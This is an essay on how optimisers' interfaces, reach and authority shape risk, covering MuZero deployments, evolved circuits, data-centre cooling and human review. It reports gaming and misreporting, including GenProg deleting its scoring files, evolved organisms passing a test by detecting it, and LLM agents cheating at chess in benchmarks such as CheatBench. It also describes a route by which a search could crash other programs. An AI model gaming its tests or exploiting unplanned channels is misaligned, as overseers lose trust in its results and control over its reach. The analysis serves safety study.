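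A third scoring method, which subtracted a penalty for overshooting and adjusted the penalty's weight during training, worked badly. The team found it hard to tune, and it needed 256% more bits than libvpx for the same PSNR. It overshot the target by more than 5% in about a quarter of attempts and hardly ever finished close to it. The algorithm and interface therefore do not guarantee competent behaviour, because the score must also be one that training can use.

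The savings were much smaller when measured by VMAF, which is designed to reflect how people perceive video quality. The optimiser still beat the standard encoder on average, but most of its advantage was in PSNR, which is expected because it was trained on that measure.

Mandhane and colleagues used 200 search simulations per decision in training but none in the test. Because encoding has to be quick, they took the QP to which the policy network gave the highest probability. The published results therefore describe a network that had learned from search but was run without it. As with chess networks that play without an explicit search, we cannot tell from its outputs alone whether it plans internally.

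DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of about 4% across a large and diverse set of YouTube videos, following a launch on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic". Anton Zhernov of DeepMind told Kahn that the system was in use on most YouTube videos. The 4% figure is the company's own, and the announcement doesn't specify whether the live version uses the search.

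Real viewers also exposed a problem with slideshows. People care about the slides, but MuZero often used more bits on the brief transitions between them, because more was changing there. The live score, whatever measures it combined, evidently didn't reflect what people look at in a slideshow. YouTube's engineers solved this by adding fixed rules for such videos to the software around the network, so the safety or quality of the live system can't be judged from the network alone.

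Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that the company later extended the work to decisions about how the encoder groups frames and which frames it uses as references. In the earlier tests, libvpx had made those decisions. The extension gave the optimiser more outputs and saved more bits, though the company didn't say how many. But the optimiser still produced a compressed video. Adding outputs enlarges the strategy space but adds little to the optimiser's reach if the new outputs affect the same things as the old ones.

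### The U-2 flight

The U-2 is a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, usually flown by one pilot. On 15 December 2020, one flew from Beale Air Force Base in California with a program called ARTUµ on board. *AI Copilot*, a U.S. Air Force press release about the flight, states that the program handled "sensor employment and tactical navigation" while the pilot flew the aircraft. The mission was reconnaissance during a simulated missile strike. ARTUµ mainly searched for enemy missile launchers while the pilot watched for hostile aircraft, and both used the same radar.

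The press release doesn't mention MuZero, but Will Roper, then the Air Force's assistant secretary for acquisition, wrote in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2020) that his team had modified "µZero gaming algorithms" to operate the radar. Because DeepMind had published the algorithm, the Air Force team could decide what to connect it to. DeepMind told Kahn (2020), in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots*, that it had no part in the project and had learned of it from the press.

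In an opinion piece for *Popular Mechanics*, which Slashdot excerpted in *AI Just Controlled a Military Plane For the First Time Ever*, Roper called ARTUµ the "mission commander" and wrote that it made the final decision on whether to use the radar to hunt missiles or protect the aircraft. The pilot could not override it. According to Kahn, an Air Force spokesman said the team had deliberately left out an override to provoke thought and learning during the test.

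Roper also described a tight limit on what this "mission commander" could control. The software worked like a breaker box, giving ARTUµ complete control of the radar while switching off its access to other subsystems. Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* adds that the program could not use the aircraft's other sensors, and that this may have made it less effective because passive receivers often indicate where to point the radar.

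The program's part in navigation is less clear. Engadget reported that the program determined where the pilot should fly, which is more specific than anything in the press release. Defense One's *The Air Force Used AI to Operate the Radar on a U-2* described it mainly as a radar operator. Futurism, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the program never flew the plane or controlled weapons. These accounts can all be true if the program only recommended a course, but that is not in the press release. An analyst told Breaking Defense that the announcement had too little detail to show what limits the Air Force had set.

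Before the flight, the Air Force trained the program in simulation. The press release cites over half a million training iterations, while Roper told Aviation Week there were more than a million simulated missions. According to Kahn's account of Roper's article, the program earned points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the simulated U-2 was shot down.

The balance between the reward for finding targets and the penalty for being shot down matters because the same radar has to serve both purposes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each target is worth 1 point and being shot down loses 5. A plan that finds an extra 0.5 targets on average but raises the chance of being shot down by 8 percentage points gains 0.5 and loses 0.4, so the optimiser should choose it. If being shot down lost 10 points, the same plan would lose 0.8 and the optimiser should reject it. On the real flight,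 the pilot could not take the radar back and so had to accept the balance the designers had set.

The aircraft's simulated survival was in the optimisation scope because the score included it. In combat, the real pilot's safety would have been in the program's reach, because the radar's direction affected which threats the pilot could see. How well optimising for simulated survival protects a real pilot depends on the simulation. Aviation Week noted that the test involved no enemy trying to fool the program, and Roper expected such attacks to work. He told Hitchens (2020), in *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready*, that systems based on games with known rules would be vulnerable in war. He also said that AI should have more of a supporting role on crewed aircraft, and that the Air Force still needed a way to certify it.

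Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Kahn that the test was only a small step from letting software direct lethal action. He pointed out that reconnaissance in the exercise helped to select targets for a missile strike. The strike was simulated, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the program could fire a weapon. In a real strike, people or other machines could use its radar findings to carry out an attack, with no change to what the program itself can output.

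### The three deployments compared

The deployments share a method of learning and planning, but each used a separately trained network, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Mandhane and colleagues also changed the network's design, partly by adding predictions of frame size and quality, which they found crucial for planning. Roper said the Air Force had modified the algorithm too, but public accounts give few details.

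| | Board games | VP9 compression tests | U-2 flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Recent board positions | Measurements of all frames, results so far, clip length and target bitrate | Radar data; other inputs unclear |
| Actions | A legal move | A QP from 0 to 255 for each frame | Use of the radar; role in navigation unclear |
| Authority | The game software carries out the move | The encoder applies the QP | Final say over the radar, with no pilot override |
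| Score in training | −1, 0 or +1 for the result | Usually +1 or −1 against past attempts | Points for targets found, deductions for being shot down |
| Search in use | 800 simulations per move | None | Unclear |
| Reach | The board, the opponent's replies and the result | Picture quality and file size; on a live service, also viewers and network traffic | Radar coverage, the pilot's knowledge of threats and the simulated strike |
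| Optimisation scope | Later positions and the result | Pixel error and file size | Simulated targets found and simulated losses |

In all three cases a computer could calculate the training score without waiting for events in the outside world, which kept the optimisation scope small. The possible harm differs greatly because it depends on reach and authority. A bad chess move loses a game, a bad QP blurs a few frames, and a bad radar decision in combat could kill a pilot.

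The defence of MuZero on LessWrong was about deceptive alignment. It applies fairly well to the compression tests, because the network receives no information about its training or future use and each attempt is scored separately. The argument is harder to check for the U-2, because the Air Force has published little about the inputs. But even proof that ARTUµ was not deceptive would not address the main worry about that flight, because a program can point a radar in the wrong direction without being deceptive.

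The limits on the three systems also differ in how easily people can change them. A chess program's list of legal moves follows from the rules of the game. Engineers choose which codec settings to expose, and they had added more by 2023. According to Roper, operators could adjust the U-2's switches for each mission. A statement that ARTUµ controls only the radar therefore describes one setting of those switches.

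Researchers have continued to widen the range of tasks that MuZero-style methods can handle. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies when such methods can provably learn a useful model of a simple control system from partial and noisy measurements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero as one of a family of systems that plan with learned models. Another, Sampled MuZero, considers only a sample of the possible actions, so it can work where there are too many to list, as with a motor that can turn at any speed. A third, Stochastic MuZero, adds chance events to the learned model, which matters for systems such as wireless networks, where users move unpredictably.

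## When the real interface is wider than the documented one

Published accounts of MuZero's deployments describe the channels its designers intended. A system may also have channels that nobody planned or noticed, and an optimiser can come to use any of them that affect its score. It doesn't need to understand them, because selection keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why. If such a channel exists, the causal influence diagram is missing an arrow, and a proof based on the diagram may not apply to the real system.

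Some of the best-documented examples come from evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidate designs, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat.

### A circuit that relied on unconnected parts

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. He used a 100-cell corner of the chip. Each cell can perform a simple logic function and pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set all the functions and connections, and each generation contained 50 strings. The algorithm loaded every string onto the real chip and measured how the circuit behaved.

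The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at one voltage for the first and another for the second. An engineer would normally use a clock or a timing component, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure periods up to about 100,000 times longer than that.

Each test played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was

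F = (1/10) · |k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz)|

Here i is the output voltage added up over one burst. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that simply copying the input to the output would score zero. The formula rewards a difference in output between the two tones, however the circuit produces it.

The run lasted two to three weeks. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. To find out which parts mattered, Thompson traced every path of wires that could lead to the output. These paths included only about half the cells. He then looked for the largest set of cells he could fix at constant values without harming performance. Cells with no wired path to the output should all have been in that set, but some were not, and fixing one of them badly disrupted the circuit.

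Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The wiring diagram showed the wires accurately but not every way one cell could affect another.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. During evolution the chip had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C. When Thompson warmed it to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output became unsteady for one of the tones. When he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

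*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, gives a stronger version of this result, in which the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited the manufacturing quirks of one chip. Thompson's measurements support a milder conclusion. The circuit worked throughout the ten-degree range in which it had evolved and lost only some of its performance in a new region of the chip, although it also performed worse on a second chip of the same type.

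No setting of the 1,800 bits could damage the chip, because each internal connection carries signals in only one direction and two outputs can never drive the same wire. Thompson could therefore let the algorithm try any string without checking it first. This limit held even for a very strange circuit because it covered every possible configuration and did not depend on the cells behaving as logic gates.

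### An oscillator that received radio signals

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steadily alternating signal. The target was 25 kHz, without the capacitors that usually provide the timing. The algorithm could connect ten transistors in any arrangement through a board of programmable switches. Its score was

F = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f > 60 Hz

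F = a otherwise

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over a test of about two milliseconds, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. The longer term in the formula rewards a steady frequency close to the target. Layzell rewarded strength separately because random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so selection would otherwise have had nothing to improve in the early generations. This separate reward meant that even noise could earn points.

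The designers set the 60 Hz threshold to exclude hum from Britain's 50 Hz electricity supply, so they had foreseen one outside signal, but they had not foreseen radio.

Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady for long enough to score well in such a short test. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand near them.

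Other circuits relied on the laboratory equipment. Some used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. Others stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the power supply was extensively filtered. Reloading such a circuit made it work again with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

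The radio signals gave the circuits an unplanned input. They did not extend what the circuits could affect, because a circuit could not change what the computers transmitted. But the input still made the score unreliable, since a circuit could score highly without being an oscillator.

In both experiments, the researchers deliberately removed the rules that engineers use to keep circuits predictable, so the results don't show that ordinary electronics contains many such surprises. Bird and Layzell accept that restoring those rules would make evolved circuits easier to understand but would rule out some unconventional designs. Thompson proposed instead to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a design that relied on one chip's quirks would score badly. He warned that this might not work, because nobody can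 test every combination of conditions.

### Searching in a simulator and on real hardware

A simulator leaves out many physical channels. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search cannot evolve a truly new kind of sensor, because the programmer has to specify beforehand which stimuli can affect which parts. A simulated circuit board receives no radio signals unless somebody has programmed them in. When Bird and Layzell simulated their oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

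A search run in a simulator can exploit anything the code does, including things the programmer did not intend. Lehman and colleagues describe virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved to swim. The simulator approximated motion in time steps, which worked well for ordinary movement but became inaccurate for fast movement. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors built up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some of his solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero and gave a perfect score for gentle braking.

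These solutions would be useless in a real pool or on a real carrier, while the evolved circuits did produce their measured outputs, at least in the laboratory where they evolved. Simulators are easier to repair, though, because an engineer can in principle read all of a simulator's code, but nobody can list every physical effect in a laboratory. Sims's creatures found realistic ways to move once he had fixed the errors.

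Confinement to a computer limits an optimiser less when its outputs are programs. GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, evolves changes to a program and runs each candidate. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a candidate's output matched correct answers in a set of text files. One candidate deleted those files, after which the scoring code gave perfect scores to it and to the other candidates. GenProg's documented output was a piece of code, but running that code let it delete files, including the ones that determined its score.

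Unplanned inputs can affect software too. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the surviving organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. After Ofria made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, some organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so they could pass the test by chance.

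Ofria's result matters for the argument that MuZero is not deceptively aligned, which relies partly on MuZero's inputs containing nothing about training or deployment. Ofria's organisms received no description of his test either, but they could distinguish it from normal running by a regularity in their ordinary inputs. His test had selected them by deleting the others, so they had not planned to deceive him. A board-game program would also need an incentive from its score to behave differently under test, and MuZero's published score provides none.

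### Could a chess search interfere with other programs?

Participants in an online forum argued about whether chess software could acquire this kind of unplanned reach. A sceptic pointed out that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without trying to shut down other processes on their computers to get more computing power. Another participant thought a tree search would never find such a strategy, though a chess program produced by evolution might.

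A third participant described how a chess program's learning tree search could cause another program to be shut down, with no action for controlling other programs and no knowledge that they exist. The search stores the positions it has examined, so a larger search uses more memory. If the computer runs out, the operating system may free memory by ending a program, possibly one other than the chess program. The search could then examine more positions and play better. Training might therefore reinforce searching very widely early in the game, simply because the program won more often afterwards.

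The search itself would not select this habit, because it compares moves on an internal board that contains no other programs. Training could select it, because training uses the results of games that a real computer has played. The path would be

search habits → memory use → other programs end → more memory → stronger play → result

Several features of the design have to line up for this path to exist, and changing any one of them breaks it.

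| Feature | Path possible | Path excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the search | It can grow until the computer runs out of memory | A fixed limit keeps it well within the available memory |
| Operating system | It may end other programs to free memory | It ends only the chess program |
| Use of extra memory | The program searches more positions | The program searches the same number as before |
| Control of the search | The network affects how quickly the search grows | Fixed rules set its growth |
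| Learning | Game results change the network | Nothing changes after a game |

MuZero runs a fixed 800 simulations per move in board games, which limits the size of its search, and spare memory doesn't increase that number. A program with fixed rules and no learning might use up the memory by accident and crash another program, but nothing would select for that effect. In the terms used earlier, the other program would be within the first program's reach but outside its optimisation scope.

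The participant who proposed the mechanism conceded that in AlphaZero the benefit might be lost in the noise of training. It would be easier to learn in a variant whose network directly controls how the search expands. The sceptic replied that the mechanism depends on details of memory management, which a programmer could fix with a simple cap, and that general theories about goal-directed systems would not have revealed the problem. That is fair, but it also means that "this program can only choose moves" is not a complete safety argument. Even a formal proof about the program's source code might not cover how the operating system manages memory.

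No participant produced a chess program that had done this, but there is a precedent in a simpler game. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player often won by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. Opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. The evolved player submitted only moves, but these could crash another program because the board had no edge. A chess move cannot do this in the same way because it has to fit on 64 squares.

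### The same game with a command line

Language models now play chess through interfaces of very different widths. *Game Arena* (2026) uses a narrow one, in which the model receives the current position and the moves so far and returns one move. If the move is illegal, the software asks for another, and the model loses the game after four failed attempts. *LLM CHESS* (2025) lets the model view the board, list the legal moves or make a move.

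*Agent Plasticity* (2026), which measures whether agents improve through experience, uses a much wider interface. Besides submitting moves, the model can run commands and Python code, use a library of existing tools and write files to a temporary folder. The experiment permits all of this, so none of it is cheating.

| | What the model can do | What its outputs can affect |
|---|---|---|
| *Game Arena* | Return a move | The game |
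| *LLM CHESS* | View the board, list legal moves, make a move | The game |
| *Agent Plasticity* | Make moves, run commands and code, write temporary files | The game, the files and anything else that the computer's permissions allow |

The task in all three is to win at chess. A rule that rejects illegal moves covers everything the model can do in *Game Arena*, but only one of its channels in *Agent Plasticity*. The other channels need separate controls, such as the read-only setting that protects the tool library in *Agent Plasticity*.

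Some models with a wider interface use it in ways their instructions forbid. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) credits a 2025 Palisade Research study by Bondarenko and colleagues with an early demonstration in what it calls a toy chess setting. A newer benchmark, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), asked agents to win chess and Go games from favourable positions in an environment where forbidden help was also available. The share of games in which an agent tried to cheat ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 100% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 25% and GPT-6 Sol at 82%.

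These rates depend on the setting as well as the model. One part of the setting is the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's own harness with a general one, Astra's rate in the games rose from 25% to 57.5%, while Kimi K3's fell from 30.6% to 13.9%. Changing one sentence of a chess prompt also sharply reduced cheating. An earlier version had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which left it unclear whether they could use an engine. The new version asked them to show their ability against other players.

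A score of 0% is also weaker evidence of safety than a missing channel. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted. They found that, on four tasks outside board games, older models discovered fewer of these opportunities and used fewer of those they discovered. A developer who tests a weak model might therefore conclude that an interface is safe and then connect a stronger model to it. In *Game Arena*, by contrast, no model, however capable, can ask another program for help through the move channel.

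A model can still cheat through a narrow interface. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, two of which were multiple-choice questions. In one of these two, the prompt included a statement that a particular wrong answer would earn the most points, and models chose it often enough to make this one of the three settings with the highest average rates of cheating. Removing a command line would not have helped, because the model only needed to name an answer. The narrow interface did limit the damage, since the worst outcome was a wrong answer.

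The same study is relevant to Leong's question about whether less reinforcement learning would make AI safer. In four pairs of models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited its instructions 32% to 170% more often. The increase was much larger in coding tasks than in others. The versions with additional training were also better at the more complicated tasks, so some of the difference may come from a greater ability to carry out exploits.

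Phan and colleagues cite incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which test environments meant to be closed turned out to have routes to live outside systems. A developer who claims that a test cannot affect the outside world therefore has to check the test environment's actual connections as well as its design.

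## When an optimiser's output changes from advice to action

A cooling program may output only a water temperature, such as 45°F. That number can go by email to an operator, who can ignore it, or directly to a chiller, which starts cooling. The program, its inputs and its score may be the same in both cases. The difference is the output's authority, which determines what happens after the program produces it.

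### Four levels of authority

| Level | If nobody responds | What can stop a bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing happens | The person who would have to carry it out |
| Default | It takes effect | A person who notices and overrides it in time |
| Automatic action within limits | It takes effect if it passes fixed checks | The checks, and perhaps a supervisor |
| Automatic action without review | It takes effect | Nothing at the time |

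Suppose a faulty sensor leads the program to recommend switching off a chiller on a hot afternoon. In this invented example, the operator reads half of the program's outputs, catches 80% of the bad ones among those, and accepts the others they read. If the output is advice, a bad one takes effect only when the operator reads it and misses the error, which happens 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time. If it is a default, it takes effect unless the operator reads it and catches the error, which happens 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of the time. If the program acts automatically, fixed checks that block 70% of bad outputs would let 30% take effect, and with no checks or review, all of them would. A default can therefore be more dangerous than automatic action with good limits, even though it appears to leave a person in charge.

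In a causal graph, advice affects the chiller only through the operator's decision. The effects of any setting the operator would always refuse are therefore outside the program's reach. Connecting the program directly to the chiller brings them within reach. The optimisation scope can stay the same, because the program may rank settings by predicted energy use whether or not anyone applies them.

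### Google's cooling system

Google's data centres went through this change between 2016 and 2018. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that learned from past readings by thousands of sensors. Its score was predicted average power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would stay within operating limits.

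In live tests the system cut cooling energy by up to 40%. Evans and Gao equate this with a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, for example, that would lower it to about 1.10. The 40% and 15% figures are the company's own. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a 2018 paper by Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

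Jim Gao led the work and later founded a company that sells such systems. He described the pilot in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. Experts reviewed each recommendation and entered it by hand. Some recommendations looked so odd that Gao and the operators thought the system had learned the wrong thing, but they tried them anyway and energy use fell. The operators grew tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for instructions.

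Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out and asked for the same savings without the manual steps. This led to a system that controls the plant directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud reads the sensors, chooses the settings with the lowest predicted energy use and sends them to the plant.

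Google added eight safeguards to the new system. Before acting, the program discards options in which it has low confidence, and two layers of software check the settings it chooses. The first layer applies safety constraints that operators defined, and the second runs on the plant's local control system with its own constraints. The system also monitors for violations and keeps the cloud and the plant in constant communication. If the program breaks a constraint, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state without sudden changes. Conventional control rules remain available as a backup, and an operator can override the program at any time.

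Google also restricted the program to a narrower range of operation than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. Within those limits, the program could now apply settings that an operator would have refused, but settings outside them could no longer take effect, even if an operator would have been willing to try them. Operators in the pilot had been willing to try advice they thought wrong.

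Savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more data. The 30% is an average reduction over time in energy per unit of cooling, relative to past performance, while the 40% was a maximum from the pilot. Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether direct control saved more or less than advice. Gamble and Gao also planned to widen the limits as the technology matured, and any safety argument that relied on the 2018 limits would need to be rechecked after each change.

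### Trials in two commercial buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe in much more detail how such a controller works. They tested a program called BCOOLER on the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER's core algorithm resembled the one in Google's data centres.

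Every five minutes BCOOLER considers up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Ten neural networks predict the results of each combination over the next 15 minutes. Their average prediction is μ, and σ measures how much they disagree. The program keeps a combination only if, for each limit u on a sensor reading,

μ + σ ≤ u

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict 44.2°F on average. If σ is 0.5, adding it gives 44.7 and the program keeps the combination. If σ is 1.0, the sum is 45.2 and the program discards it. The program usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding σ as a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it instead favours promising options whose predictions are uncertain, so that it can learn from the results. It therefore runs about 14 small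 experiments a day on a working plant, and nobody approves them individually.

The program had to satisfy 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Software can guarantee the constraints on settings, because it can reject a forbidden setting before sending it, but meeting those on sensor readings depends on correct predictions. Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER met these constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to that of the conventional controller, which also broke some of them.

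Some constraints protected things that the energy score did not measure. For example, chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. The facility managers had never needed to write down their limits so precisely, and some of the limits conflicted, leaving the program with no permitted action. Other limits ruled out settings that the conventional controller used routinely. The team relaxed constraints as it found these problems, so what the program could do depended on continuing negotiations between engineers and managers.

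A limit also depends on the sensor used to check it. In one case, the limit was 45°F at the sensor on the main supply pipe, but the sensors inside a chiller read 2°F higher than that sensor. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, because the main sensor would then read 45°F. This was the intended behaviour and it saved energy. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, BCOOLER could have met the limit while supplying water at the wrong temperature.

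Good predictions on past data were poor evidence that the program was ready to act. Early versions of the model often predicted energy use from the weather and other conditions without using the settings. They still scored well because the conventional controller had rarely varied many of its settings. But a program that chooses settings by their predicted effects needs a model that can predict what happens when those settings change. Luo and colleagues therefore built dozens of tests from expert knowledge, such as whether the model predicted that running an unnecessary chiller would waste energy, and used the combined result to decide whether to deploy a new version.

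The conventional controller ran the system by default, and BCOOLER's settings took effect only after the building system's operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The team or the building-management company, Trane, could also stop BCOOLER by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to restart it.

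To measure savings, the team alternated days between the two controllers for three months at each site. It excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Alternating the controllers supports a firmer conclusion than Google's comparison with past performance, although the trials covered only two sites and neither lasted a full year.

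### How operators run cooling systems now

Public sources disagree about Google's current arrangement. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports, without naming a source, that operators review and carry out the recommendations and that Google plans more automation. If so, Google has returned to its 2016 arrangement, but the magazine may be out of date. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centres in 2025 but doesn't mention AI control of cooling.

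Other companies describe direct control more clearly. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that controls settings such as airflow, which determines supply fan speed. Phaidra, Gao's company, says its agents control liquid cooling across a 100-megawatt cluster of AI chips. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues that reported savings of 14–21% in a working data centre.

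Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 800 data-centre owners and operators for *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* and found that they trusted AI most in lower-risk uses such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. They trusted AI much less to change equipment settings by itself, according to Techstrong IT's *Survey Enterprise IT Shifts Off Premises as AI Reshapes Data Centers*. The share who believed that AI improves efficiency fell from 58% in 2025 to 52%. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

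### AlphaDev and the scheduling trial

A cooling controller makes a new decision every few minutes for one plant. AlphaDev, a version of AlphaZero that searches for faster computer code, produces a routine that millions of programs can run unchanged. AlphaDev's score depended only on whether a candidate routine was correct and how fast it ran.

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaDev's sorting routines were 70% more efficient than the existing ones for short sequences and about 1.7% more efficient for sequences of over 250,000 items. The company added them to the LLVM project's standard library for C++, a widely used programming language. It also contributed a routine for hashing, which turns data into short codes for quick retrieval, to another open-source library. Computers run sorting and hashing routines of all kinds, including AlphaDev's, trillions of times a day.

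After developers adopt the library, nobody reviews each sort. The routine can help produce search results, shop orders and anything else that depends on sorted data. But none of these affected AlphaDev's score, so the search did not select routines for their effects on them. A correct routine also returns the same order as the one it replaces, so the change mainly saves time and energy.

The main danger with a sorting routine is an error that spreads to every program using the library. Engineers can check for errors before release because correct sorting is clearly defined. Three items can arrive in only six orders, or 13 arrangements if some may be equal, so a tester can try all of them on a routine that works purely by comparing items. A cooling controller cannot be tested this way because the right setting changes with the weather and the condition of the machines.

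Google DeepMind also tried AlphaZero on Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Borg relies on hand-written rules that have to suit every mix of jobs. AlphaZero learned to produce rules for particular mixes, and in trials this reduced the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19%. A 19% reduction would, for example, lower that proportion from 20% to about 16%.

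A scheduling rule falls between a cooling setting and a sorting routine because people can examine it once before it makes many decisions, but its results depend on which jobs arrive. Packing machines more tightly could leave less spare capacity when demand jumps. Whether an optimiser would avoid that depends on whether its score or constraints cover delays. Google DeepMind's account of the trial omits the score and constraints, whether the rules controlled live jobs, and what checks applied to them.

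### Whether human review keeps an optimiser advisory

Developers often describe a system as safe because a person makes the final decision. Whether they are right depends on the person as well as the system. The best evidence comes from settings such as courts, where judges receive computer-generated recommendations about defendants.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, includes a study of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool used in decisions about release before trial. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), by contrast, participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in 7% of cases.

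The two numbers can both be right because they measure different things. A judge may follow a recommendation because it matches a decision they had already made. If judges without the tool would have made the same choice 65% of the time, a rate of 70% could reflect a small influence. The 7% figure is closer to a measure of influence, but it comes from people who were not judging a real defendant.

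Neither number measures how well reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them bad, and a reviewer follows 70 and rejects 30. If those 30 include all the bad ones, none of the bad ones gets through. A reviewer who follows the same 70% but chooses at random will let about seven of the 10 through.

The evidence on whether people reject the right recommendations is mixed. Green and Chen (2019) gave participants case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. According to the review *Man and machine*, the score made participants' predictions more accurate, but they were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone, so on average adding their own judgement made the predictions worse. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a defendant's age, employment and race helped predict when judges departed from a tool's sentencing advice. But a 2025 study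 in the same review found that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Having those judges check the recommendations would be a useful safeguard if somebody could identify them in advance.

Reviewers' behaviour also changes with experience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their earlier habits. It also cites an experiment in which flight crews checked other sources less when an automated aid was present. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) models three possible changes, in which people come to trust a tool too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when to rely on it.

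The same paper shows mathematically that growing over-reliance can distort an experiment. Suppose researchers decide at random, case by case, whether a reviewer sees the tool's recommendation. Habits formed in cases with a recommendation may carry over to cases without one, making the two sets of decisions more alike. If the tool is better than guessing, the estimate of its effect becomes more negatively biased as the experiment continues. But a short trial may end before the habits have formed. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from online workers. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) points out that they lack the knowledge and institutional setting of real decision-makers.

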